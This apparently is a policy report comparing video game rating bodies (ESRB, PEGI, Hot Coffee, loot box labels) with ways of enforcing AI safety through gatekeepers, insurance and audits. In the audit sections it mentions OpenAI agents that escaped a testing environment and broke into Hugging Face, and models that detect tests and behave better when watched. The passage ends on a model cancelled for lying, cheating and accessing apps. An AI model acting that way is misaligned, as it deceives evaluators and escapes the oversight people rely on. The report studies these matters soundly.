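Publishers accept the ESRB's contracts, including its fines, because console makers and shops can keep unrated games from reaching customers. The home console Nintendo launched in the United States in 1985 had a chip that blocked unlicensed games, and control over licensing became standard among console makers. The major ones now refuse to license games without an ESRB rating. Most large shops won't stock unrated games either, and both groups generally refuse games rated Adults Only.

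A publisher that skips the rating therefore loses most of the console market at once. Nobody has to investigate, hold a hearing or collect a fine, because anyone can see that the label is missing. The console makers Nintendo and Sega had their own reasons to cooperate. They had helped found the trade association behind the ESRB, and the hearings in Congress had embarrassed them as well.

Companies can bypass a ratings system if shops sell unrated products, as happened with films. Studios would release a film in cinemas with an R rating and then sell an "unrated" DVD with extra footage, which retailers stocked beside the rated one. In 2008 the unrated version outsold the rated version for 12 of the 15 top-selling violent titles. The FTC quotes an advertisement that promoted the lack of a rating by calling the film "too hardcore for theaters". Target, Best Buy and Walmart sold both games and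 DVDs. If they had refused unrated DVDs as they refused unrated games, studios would have had a strong reason to submit the longer versions for a rating.

A console maker checks that a game has a rating, but not whether the publisher described the game honestly to get it. If a publisher conceals a scene, the board itself has to find out.

Enforcement is also weaker where the gatekeeper has no interest in the board's label. Steam does not require a rating, so a publisher can sell PC owners a game that the console makers would reject. Apple controls what runs on an iPhone about as tightly as Nintendo controls its consoles, but it uses its own age labels. In 2009 the FTC found that AT&T, Sprint and Verizon were selling phone games without rating information, including versions of games that the ESRB had rated Mature on consoles. The board could not force any of these companies to use its ratings.

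### When breaking a rule pays

A simple condition captures the difference between a fine and a closed gate. Let *p* be the chance that a company is caught, *F* the fine, *L* the income it can expect to lose because gatekeepers refuse its product, and *G* its gain from breaking the rule. A company that cares only about money will comply when

*p* × *F* + *L* > *G*

The fine, *F*, hardly matters to a publisher that skips the rating, because the loss, *L*, is so large. The fine and the chance of detection, *p*, matter much more when a publisher hides a scene, because *L* is then small unless someone finds the scene.

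The ESRB's maximum fine is $1 million. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a November 2026 securities filing, according to Fortune. At that rate, the company would take in enough to cover the fine in less than eight minutes.

Suppose a developer of this size could skip some required safety tests and release a model two weeks early, raising its revenue by 5 per cent during those weeks. It would gain about $129 million. If it had an even chance of being caught, a $1 million fine would cost it $500,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $258 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable.

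A gatekeeper could achieve the same thing without a fine. If cloud companies accounted for a quarter of the developer's sales and suspended its models for a week when they learned of the breach, the developer would lose about $323 million. With a 50% chance that nobody finds out, the expected loss is about $162 million, which is still more than the gain.

The 5 per cent, the quarter of sales and the even chance are assumptions, and treating revenue as profit exaggerates both the gain and the loss from a suspension. Developers also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, and many of their leaders care about safety for its own sake. But the gap between $500,000 and $129 million is so wide that different assumptions would rarely close it. An industry body for AI that copied only the ESRB's fines would give its largest members almost no financial reason to comply.

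### Who could close the gate to an AI model

Four kinds of organisation could make AI developers comply, roughly as console makers and shops do with game publishers. Each has something developers want, but foreign developers and those who release open-weight models have ways around all four.

| Gatekeeper | What it could refuse | How an open-weight model escapes | How a foreign developer escapes |
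|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Computing power, or a place among the models it sells | Users run it on their own machines or with another host | It uses data centres at home and serves customers over the internet |
| App store | The chatbot's app | Users install it on a PC without going through a store | Customers open the chatbot in a web browser |
| Insurer | Cover against large claims | People who copy and alter the model may have no insurance | It stays out of countries that require cover |
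| Government buyer | Public contracts | Private users can still download it | It sells to other customers |

Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to the console makers, since training a frontier model takes far more computing power than most organisations own, and many businesses reach AI models through a cloud service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting a model while it is running for users. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. The assessment does not show that these methods would work as regulation, and it assumes that whoever runs the model is cooperative and that users have at most moderate skills.

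Ansari finds none of the 20 adequate against a capable government running a model for itself. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can remove the safeguards inside it, although controls on the host's platform may remain. These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

Ansari also discusses earlier proposals that cloud companies should verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Checking identities is fairly easy for training, where a few large customers book enormous amounts of computing for weeks. It is much harder once a model is in use, because the provider handles a very large number of small, often automated requests, and inspecting them intrudes on users' privacy.

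Cloud companies might not want to shut out a developer. Google's own frontier models would give it a conflict of interest, but console makers publish games too and still require ratings for everyone's. Bargaining power is the bigger difference, because a console maker deals with many publishers and can easily turn one away, whereas a frontier developer may be among a cloud company's largest customers. If one provider refused it, a rival would have a strong incentive to take the business. The providers would have to act together, and unless a law required them to, an agreement among them could raise the same antitrust problem that Thomas identified for developers.

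App stores could act faster, because they already review apps and remove those that break their rules. A developer removed from the iPhone's app store would suffer less than a game publisher refused a console licence, because people could still use its chatbot in the phone's browser. Businesses that connect their own software to a model don't use an app store.

A government can require a completed safety audit from every company that wants to sell it AI, much as a shop can require a rating for every game it stocks. The effect depends on how much of a developer's income comes from public contracts. If the share is 2 per cent, a developer with quarterly revenue of $17 billion would lose $340 million a quarter by losing all its public contracts. That is a large sum, but a developer might accept the loss to stay ahead of its rivals. Officials could also use contracts to put political pressure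 on developers.

### Insurance

Insurers have a financial reason to care about safety because they pay when something goes wrong. They can inspect a company, charge it more if it is careless, or refuse to cover it. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' influence on safety outweighs moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

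Some insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter laws, but others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt bystanders. Customers do little to punish carelessness in these cases, and the company may not have enough money to pay for the damage. If a $10 billion disaster would bankrupt a company, the company has no extra financial reason to avoid a $100 billion one, but an insurer covering the larger sum does.

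Trout does not expect such insurance to develop on its own, since ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. He suggests that legislators require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. An insurer owned by a single developer would not meet the requirement, because the developer would then be judging itself.

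A jointly owned insurer would also be an industry body, but unlike the planned standards authority, it would make the other members help pay for a disaster that one of them caused. Each member would therefore have a direct reason to want its rivals inspected properly, whereas Thomas only hopes that competition will provide one. The members might still agree to inspect one another leniently if they all thought a disaster unlikely, and Trout himself lists overconfidence among the industry's problems.

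An insurer can also require inspections as a condition of cover while a developer runs a model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, neither the insurer nor the developer can see what people do with their copies. The insurer could price that risk only if courts held the original developer responsible for it. If courts did not, publishing a model's files might look safer to the developer than keeping them.

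### Models that nobody can recall

A site that hosts open-weight models could refuse any model that had not passed safety tests. This would make the model harder to find, but existing copies could appear elsewhere. Thomas's register of approved models would bind businesses such as banks and hospitals, but not a criminal group or a foreign government.

The last effective point of control over an open-weight model is therefore the developer's decision to publish the files. A domestic law or an insurer could require tests before publication, while the developer still needs something from the government or the insurer. Both would have less power over a foreign developer with no assets, customers or cloud contracts in the country.

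## Whether the assessor can see what it is judging

Testing a product before release protects people only if the tester sees the parts that could cause harm. ESRB raters judge a boxed game from the publisher's written answers and video. In 2005 the board discovered that one of the most popular games in America contained scenes no rater had seen.

### Hot Coffee

*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* is a crime game by Rockstar Games, a subsidiary of the publisher Take-Two. In September 2004 the companies sent the ESRB their materials for the PlayStation 2 version. They did not mention a minigame in which the main character has sex with a girlfriend, or a set of image files that made female characters partly or completely nude. Rockstar had made both inaccessible in normal play but left them on the disc. Developers sometimes leave abandoned material in a game because deleting it late can break other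 parts.

The board rated the game Mature, and it became the top-selling game of 2004, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hidden Sex Scenes Spark Furor Over Video Game* reported. Rockstar had not clearly broken a rule. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006), the ESRB's published requirements did not yet tell publishers to disclose content that players could reach only by modifying the code.

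The PC version came out on 7 June 2005. Two days later, players posted a small program called "Hot Coffee" that unlocked the minigame. Rockstar blamed hackers, but journalists soon unlocked the minigame on a PlayStation 2 copy from October 2004. GameSpot's *San Andreas rated AO, Take-Two suspends production* explains that it must have been there from the start, because nobody can rewrite a PlayStation 2 disc and cheat codes cannot add new scenes.

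On 20 July the ESRB (2005) withdrew the Mature rating after finding explicit scenes "in a fully rendered, unmodified form" on the discs of all three versions. Shops could put an Adults Only sticker on their copies or exchange them for a new version without the minigame. In a statement published by Game Developer, the retailers' trade association promised that its members would stop selling the game immediately. According to the FTC, Take-Two put the cost of the returns at $24.5 million, more than 24 times the largest fine the ESRB can impose today.

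The FTC charged the companies with deceiving customers because they had advertised a Mature rating without mentioning the unrated content. Under a settlement in June 2006, they had to set up a system for reviewing everything in a game before submitting it for a rating. They also had to list on the packaging any relevant content they had not properly disclosed to the board. The companies paid no penalty for *San Andreas* itself, but each later violation could cost them up to $11,000.

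After an undisclosed scene embarrassed the board, the ESRB also changed its rules. Publishers now had to disclose or delete any relevant material on the disc, even if they never intended players to reach it. Gamasutra's *ESRB Demands Publisher Audit For Hidden Game Content* reported that the board also asked publishers to check their own games, going back to September 2004, and report any hidden content by 9 January 2006. The board threatened larger fines, but its raters continued to work from the publisher's video.

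Vance (2006), in *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance*, told Congress that no rating system could have discovered the minigame before release. Playing the game would not have revealed it, but hobbyists who searched the PlayStation disc had noticed animation files with sexual names by December 2004, half a year before anyone could play the scene. A technician with a finished disc could have noticed them too and asked Rockstar what they were for.

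A second case from the same testimony by Vance is stronger evidence against rating from a video. In 2006 the board raised the rating of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a fantasy game, from Teen to Mature. The game had some locked content, but Vance said the main reason was that it contained bloodier scenes than the publisher had submitted. Someone who played the game for long enough might have found those scenes.

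### A bill to make raters review whole games

The U.S. Senate's *Truth in Video Game Rating Act* (2006), a bill by Senator Sam Brownback, would have barred any board from rating a game until it had reviewed the playable content "in its entirety". This included hidden content that a code or modification could unlock, and publishers would have had to hand over the means of unlocking it. The bill would also have ordered a study of whether raters with no financial interest in the industry would be more accurate. Brownback reintroduced the bill in 2007, complaining that reviewers did not see a game's full content (Game Developer, *Brownback Re-Intros Truth in Video Game Rating Act*). Both versions expired without a vote.

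The bill set a standard that no board could meet for some games. Tocci (2008), in *Seeking Truth in Video Game Ratings*, points out that it makes little sense to talk of playing a game like *Pac-Man* in its entirety. Games vary from one player to the next, repeat content and can gain more after release, so a rater often cannot tell when they have seen everything.

Vance's main objection was the workload. The ESRB assigned 1,133 ratings in 2005, and she said many games took 50 hours or more. If every game took 50 hours and three raters had to finish it, the work would take about 170,000 hours a year, or 85 people working full-time. Tocci counted six full-time raters in 2007. With one player per game, the board would need 28 people, probably fewer, because many games are much shorter.

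She also argued that raters who had to be expert players would no longer represent ordinary parents. That is a good reason not to let experts choose the rating, but the board could still hire experts to find the worst scenes and show them to the raters. The British examiners who check games for PEGI play each one for about a day. This is far less than Brownback's standard would require, but it gives them a chance to find something the publisher didn't disclose.

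### What an hour of play turned up

Kimberly Thompson and Kevin Haninger of the Harvard School of Public Health checked the labels independently. With colleagues, they played games and compared what they saw with the content descriptors on the box. They published the results in *Violence in E-rated video games* (Thompson and Haninger, 2001), *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games* (Haninger and Thompson, 2004), and a study of Mature games. For the Mature study, this report uses Harvard's *Study finds M-rated video games contain violence, sexual themes, substances, and profanity* (2006).

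| Year | Games played | Selection | Content missing from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 55 rated Everyone | Convenience sample | Violence in 14 of the 32 games with no violence descriptor (44 per cent) |
| 2004 | 81 rated Teen, at least an hour each | Random | At least one kind of content in 39 games (48 per cent) |
| 2006 | A quarter of the 147 rated Mature, an hour each | Random | At least one kind of content in 81 per cent of games |

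In the Los Angeles Times' *Survey Disputes Ratings on Games* (2001), Arthur Pober, then ESRB president, objected to the researchers' definitions, which counted *Ms. Pac-Man* as violent because she eats ghosts. Vance (2006), in *Statement by ESRB President Patricia E. Vance*, replied to the third study that descriptors explain an age category and do not list everything in a game, so a Mature game full of gunfights may not need a separate warning that somebody smokes. She called the suggestion that raters play games all the way through "naïve and impractical", and cited a survey in which parents agreed with 82 per cent of the ratings.

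The researchers' figures partly support her. In the Teen sample, 77 of the 79 games in which they saw violence had a matching descriptor, but only one of the 12 in which they saw alcohol, tobacco or other drugs did. The labels were very reliable about violence, which worried parents and Congress most, but poor about these substances. The researchers also did not argue that the age categories were wrong.

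But neither side's evidence shows whether raters had seen enough. When a descriptor was missing, the publisher might have left the scene out of its video, or the raters might have seen it and thought it too minor to mention. The parents in Vance's survey judged clips of games, so their answers could not reveal scenes they weren't shown. An hour of play also misses a lot. In seven of the Teen games, Haninger and Thompson did not encounter some of the content listed on the label.

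### What an AI tester has to see

Outsiders discovered Hot Coffee because millions of people owned the disc and some of them searched it. They can examine an open-weight model in much the same way. They can only send requests to a model that runs on its developer's servers and read the replies. They have no access to a model that its developer uses only internally.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives professional testers more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence when they work, what they examine and what they publish.

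A tester who has only the public chatbot mostly learns how well its safeguards work. The tester needs a version without those safeguards to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. Some testers get early access, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI chose to allow this, and another developer could refuse.

A dangerous ability may appear only after many attempts with different instructions and tools, so testers who find nothing in two days may not have had enough time. Neither Hassabis's proposal nor any of the three American state laws guarantees outside testers a minimum period before release.

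Internal records can show whether a developer ran the tests it promised, what the results were and who decided to go ahead anyway. Google's June proposal would let auditors work from a predefined set of documents. That would protect trade secrets, but it has the same weakness as a publisher's video, since evidence of a problem may be in a document nobody thought to include.

Auditors also need to see models that only the developer's staff use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment, so an audit limited to released products could have missed them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it deserves.

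| Level | What the auditors do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | Assess risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
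| 4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, even the best AI audits in early 2026 depended on the company's honesty, much as the ESRB's raters did in 2004. An auditor at level 4 would have found the equivalent of Hot Coffee. Level 2 is achievable now and would make concealment harder, though it would not guarantee that an auditor found what was hidden.

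Developers reasonably worry about secrecy, because a leaked model or security plan could do serious damage. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. An AI developer could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive records on its premises. Some of the authors work for organisations that test or certify products and would gain business from more auditing, but the comparison with financial audits still holds.

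The paper also warns that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. It recommends that those findings expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. The September accord has no such rule, and its signatories can largely decide how much to show the auditors they hire.

### The dispute over talking to METR

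Formal access is of little use to an auditor if employees are afraid to answer its questions. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

Chan (2026) reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not explain further what the three researchers had done.

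Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models. According to a letter the three published, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

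Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the policy and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher whose job is to brief an evaluator may break a confidentiality rule that was badly suited to that job. A company does need such rules, since anyone who wants to steal a model has reason to target an evaluator's inbox.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they are bad for auditing. Auditors at the higher levels rely on interviews with staff, and an employee who does not know what counts as a violation will tend to say as little as possible. A developer could reduce this fear by agreeing with the auditor in advance, in writing, what staff may share. It could also have independent directors review any dismissal over contact with an auditor before it takes effect.

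### When a model recognises a test

Even for a tester with full access, a frontier model is harder to assess than a game because its behaviour varies. The hidden scene in *San Andreas* was the same for everyone who unlocked it, so one working copy was enough to settle the dispute. A frontier model produces a new response each time, and a small change in the request can change what it does. A model may also detect signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company or an unusually tidy task, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Training that rewards good behaviour in test-like situations could be enough to cause this, without anything like a human plan to deceive.

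Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. The inspectors measured the exhaust correctly, but their results were a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road.

Suppose an AI model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 ordinary tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 realistic tasks has a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 10 per cent, of seeing it at least once. If the model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in all of those, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. The tester can make up for this by running ten times as many tests. But if the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, running more won't help, and a perfect score will be worthless as evidence about ordinary use.

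Testers can make their tasks look more like real work, though a more capable model will probably be better at detecting the difference. They can study the model's internal workings for signs that it has detected a test. They can also check records of what the model did for customers or the developer's own staff. Only the developer has those records, so an outside tester can read them only if the developer agrees or a law requires it.

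## Whether a body paid by companies will act against their revenue

A loot box is far easier to find than a hidden scene in a game or a dangerous ability in an AI model, because the publisher wants players to notice it and pay for it. A ratings board that fails to label one can hardly say it lacked access. It was either careless or reluctant to upset the companies that fund it, which earn a great deal from in-game sales. *Needs, Passions and Loot Boxes* (2023) estimates that players spent about $65 billion on in-game purchases in 2022. Activision made $5.1 billion from them in 2021, 61 per cent of its income. These totals include ordinary purchases such as extra levels, but they give an idea of what publishers could lose if parents became more cautious.

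### From a players' protest to a label

In October 2017, as complaints about loot boxes grew, the ESRB said it did not consider them gambling because the player always receives something. A month later, Electronic Arts (EA) was about to release *Star Wars Battlefront II*, whose loot boxes contained items that made characters stronger. Players protested that people who paid would beat people who didn't, and EA switched off purchases with real money just before the release.

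In February 2018 the ESRB introduced an "In-Game Purchases" notice, and PEGI added a similar one later that year. The notice covered anything a player could buy inside a game, so it didn't help a parent worried about gambling. A football game that sold random packs of players carried the same notice as a puzzle game that sold extra puzzles.

The boards dealt with this two years later, on 13 April 2020, when both announced a more specific label, which now reads "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". They avoided the term "loot box" because some parents might not know it. Xiao (2023), in *Beneath the label*, objects that the label doesn't tell parents where in the game the random items are, or whether players can sell what they win for real money.

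Neither board let the new label affect the age rating, so it could reduce sales only if parents read and acted on it. It required very little of publishers, even though the boards adopted it after two and a half years of controversy.

### How often the label was missing

Leon Xiao, a legal scholar who studies loot boxes, first compared the two boards. In September 2022 he collected the games that each had given the new label, 34 from the ESRB and 64 from PEGI. Whether a game sells random items is a matter of fact, unlike how violent it is, so the boards' decisions should have matched. Both boards had rated 66 of the games, and they disagreed about 40 of them (60.6 per cent). In 35 of those 40 cases, PEGI had applied the label and the ESRB had not.

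Most of the disagreement arose because the ESRB labelled only games that it rated after the announcement, while PEGI wrote to publishers twice a year and invited them to add the label to older games. Xiao therefore recalculated without the games that a board had had no new opportunity to label, and without a few that had no loot boxes or blocked them in Europe. The boards disagreed about five of the remaining 31 games (16.1 per cent). Xiao blamed the ESRB for four of these errors and PEGI for one. PEGI admitted its mistake, but the ESRB admitted only one of its four. In the other three cases, a publisher had resubmitted an old game after April 2020 and the ESRB had copied the earlier rating.

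The lower figure is a fairer measure of how carefully the boards worked, but the higher one is closer to what parents experienced, since an American who looked up those 66 games would have found no loot box label on about half of them. Xiao asked the ESRB to label older games as PEGI did, and it refused. Even a publisher that wanted to label an old game could not change the game's entry in the ESRB's database.

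The ESRB admitted making a mistake with *Genshin Impact*, a role-playing game in which players pay for random draws of new characters. The draws are central to the game, and its developer had advertised them prominently since the game's release in 2020. The ESRB told Xiao that its testing after release had focused on content that might affect the age category or the content descriptors. The loot box label affected neither, so testers were unlikely to check it. The ESRB also told him that nobody had ever complained about an inaccurate loot box label. It corrected the rating in early 2023, more than two years after release.

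Labelling was much worse for phone games. For his second study, Xiao randomly sampled 100 of 173 high-earning games that earlier research had found to contain loot boxes. In January 2023, only 29 of them had the label on Google's Play Store. He played each of the other 71 for up to an hour and found loot boxes in every one. The sample covers only high-earning games, where a missing label matters most, so the 71 per cent figure is not an estimate for the whole store.

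Labels on Google Play come from IARC, the boards' automatic rating system. Patricia Vance, who ran the ESRB and chaired IARC, replied that the label had reached Google Play only in February 2022 and that games rated before then did not need it. By that standard, only three labels were missing. But exempting old games does more harm on phones than on consoles. EA replaces its football game every year, so the label soon appears on a new edition, whereas a successful phone game can keep earning for years under its original rating. Xiao then looked for unlabelled games released after February 2022 and easily found 11, including *Diablo Immortal*. IARC answered that developers had submitted many of them before the label existed, which outsiders cannot verify.

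Xiao sent IARC a list of 84 games that lacked the loot box label. IARC rejected five and agreed to label the other 79, and nearly all of them had the label by early February. Since the corrections came within weeks of the request, neither cost nor difficulty explains why IARC had left the ratings alone for a year. IARC has issued millions of ratings and may have neglected the old ones, so the delay doesn't prove that anyone was protecting revenue. However, the boards relied on developers to report their own loot boxes, and a developer that expected the label to reduce its sales had a reason not to report them.

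### The British industry's own rules

In July 2022 the British government decided not to legislate on loot boxes for the time being and asked the industry to protect players better. A year later Ukie, the British games trade association, published 11 principles and gave companies until 18 July 2024 to put them into practice.

Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, tested three of the principles on the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games, once before the deadline and once after. They played each game for an hour and posed as a 17-year-old whenever it asked their age. None of the games with loot boxes asked for a parent's consent before letting a minor buy one. Only 23.5 per cent disclosed that they contained loot boxes, always somewhere hard to find, and 8.6 per cent gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found.

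Two of these three rules were not new. Apple had required games to publish the odds since at least 2019, and British advertising rules already required store pages to mention loot boxes. Xiao and Lund sent their first results to the organisations concerned in June 2024 and asked for stricter enforcement. Months after the deadline, every game that had broken the rules in the first round was still breaking them.

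Xiao and Lund registered their method in advance, and their results depend on whether certain words appear on a screen. This reduces the risk that their support for stricter laws biased the findings. However, an hour of play can miss loot boxes that appear later in a game.

The principles failed partly because Ukie could not enforce them. Apple could have removed a game that broke them from its store, but it would have lost its commission on the game's in-game purchases. Console makers, by contrast, lose nothing by insisting on an ESRB rating. A company that controls which games are sold is much less likely to act against a harmful feature if it shares in the revenue from that feature.

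### What governments did

Belgium took the strictest approach. In 2018 its gambling regulator decided that selling loot boxes without a gambling licence was illegal. Some large publishers withdrew them, and Blizzard later chose not to release *Diablo Immortal* there. Yet in mid-2022, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold loot boxes. Xiao and Lund explain that the regulator had the staff and money to watch casinos, but not thousands of games from developers who were often abroad.

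Since September 2024, Australia has required newly classified games with paid loot boxes to carry at least an M rating, which recommends a game for people aged 15 and over. The M is only advice, so a shop can still sell the game to a younger child. But newly classified games that sell random items can no longer carry a label suitable for all ages.

In January 2025 the publisher of *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission, which had accused it of misleading players about the odds and real cost of winning rare prizes, and of illegally collecting children's data. The publisher also agreed not to sell loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. The ESRB had not noticed the game's loot boxes, and the largest fine it can impose is $1 million.

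A legal ban can fail as badly as a voluntary rule if nobody enforces it, as happened in Belgium. Laws have worked better than industry rules at getting games to publish the odds for loot boxes. Apple's rules required games to give the odds, and in 2021, 64 per cent of high-earning iPhone games with loot boxes in Britain did so. An earlier study found that 95.6 per cent did so in mainland China, where the law requires it, though many put the figures where players would struggle to find them.

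### PEGI and the ESRB disagree

PEGI announced new criteria for in-game sales and online features on 12 March 2026, and they apply to games submitted from June. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), which reports on a meeting with PEGI, publishers now answer four more categories of questions, and the labels and descriptors had changed little in the previous 23 years. The table combines the thresholds in Bird & Bird's *PEGI age rating classification update*, Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026) and Video Games Chronicle's *All games with loot boxes in them*.

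| Feature of a newly submitted game | PEGI label |
|---|---|
| Offers limited in time or quantity | At least 12, or 7 if spending is off until a parent turns it on |
| Paid random items, such as loot boxes and card packs | 16 by default, 18 in some cases |
| Blockchain items, such as NFTs, that players need and can trade in the game | 18 |
| Online play with no way to block or report other players | 18 |

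The remaining category covers features that reward players for returning regularly, such as daily quests.

PEGI was following Germany, whose own ratings board, the USK, has applied similar criteria since 2023, after a change in German youth protection law. According to Lewis Silkin, about one in three affected games has received a higher rating as a result.

PEGI's new criteria are the best evidence in the record of game ratings that an industry body can act against its funders' revenue. They would raise the rating of EA's football series from 3 to at least 16, which British shops must enforce. The rule on limited offers may achieve more than a warning, because a publisher can get a 7 by turning spending off by default, which also protects children whose parents never look at the label.

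The change still leaves out games that earn a lot of money. It applies to new submissions, so games already on sale keep their old labels unless PEGI reviews them. According to TechSpot, PEGI planned to review *Genshin Impact* and other older online games that remain popular. The number of games it reviews will matter more than the rule for new submissions, since Xiao's study of Google Play showed how much a board can miss by exempting old games.

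The ESRB declined to follow PEGI's new rating rules for loot boxes. It told the trade publication The Game Business that it rates a game's content and the context in which players see it, and that it has labelled random items separately since 2020 (relayed by WN Hub). The board feared that a combined rating "could be confusing" (quoted in Carcasole, *The ESRB Won't Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes*). *EA Sports FC 26* is therefore rated Everyone in America, and its only notice concerns random purchases. The ESRB also has no plans for a notice about daily quests and similar features.

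The ESRB's argument has some merit. Under PEGI's system, a football game with card packs can get the same 16 rating as a realistic war game, so a parent who cares only about violence learns less from the number than before. But PEGI still prints descriptors that give the reason for the rating. The ESRB's own categories also consider more than what a game depicts, since gambling with real money can make a game Adults Only. The ESRB could also use its yearly survey of parents to test whether they would be confused. It could show one group the European label and another the American one, then ask both what the game contains.

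Many of the same publishers pay both boards, so industry funding alone cannot explain why only PEGI acted. Governments probably explain part of the difference. PEGI takes advice from its council of national representatives, and publishers had already adapted to a separate system in neighboring Germany. The ESRB has no equivalent of either.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI has no ratings board yet, so the nearest test is whether a developer keeps to its own safety framework when doing so could cost it sales. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards a model at each level would need. The company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind, according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety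 promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its guarantee to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might become less safe. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

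Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published the same day. Its tests often could not show whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. The company also thought that no developer could meet the highest security requirements without government help. It rejected keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, because it considered this contrary to the policy's purpose.

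The new version contains narrower promises about when Anthropic would hold back a highly capable model.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every competitor | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every relevant competitor can make a strong case that its models are safe | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
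| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The company may well be right about competition, but its reasoning also means that outsiders cannot rely on a single company's promise in the situation that should worry them most. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the guarantee before rivals had forced it to choose.

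In return for withdrawing earlier commitments, Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the reports on its most capable models. In April it gave the power to approve those reviewers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors (Anthropic's log of changes). It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and grades its own progress towards them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded that the company had largely given up firm barriers to releasing a model, though he thought it more honest to withdraw the commitments openly than to break them quietly later.

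On 14 May 2025 Anthropic made a smaller change that attracted less attention, narrowing one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. That same month, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. The company argued that the dangers the standard addressed did not depend much on theft by a few employees. That may be true, but a company can avoid ever breaking a requirement if it can rewrite it just as it becomes binding.

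Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That month it gave up sales by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release. So the company was still willing to put safety first, at least for a time. But this was voluntary, and customers and governments cannot tell from its record what it would do if a rival were about to launch a similar model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the appendix on competitors.

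### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI provided better evidence that a company will sacrifice revenue for safety when it confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help.

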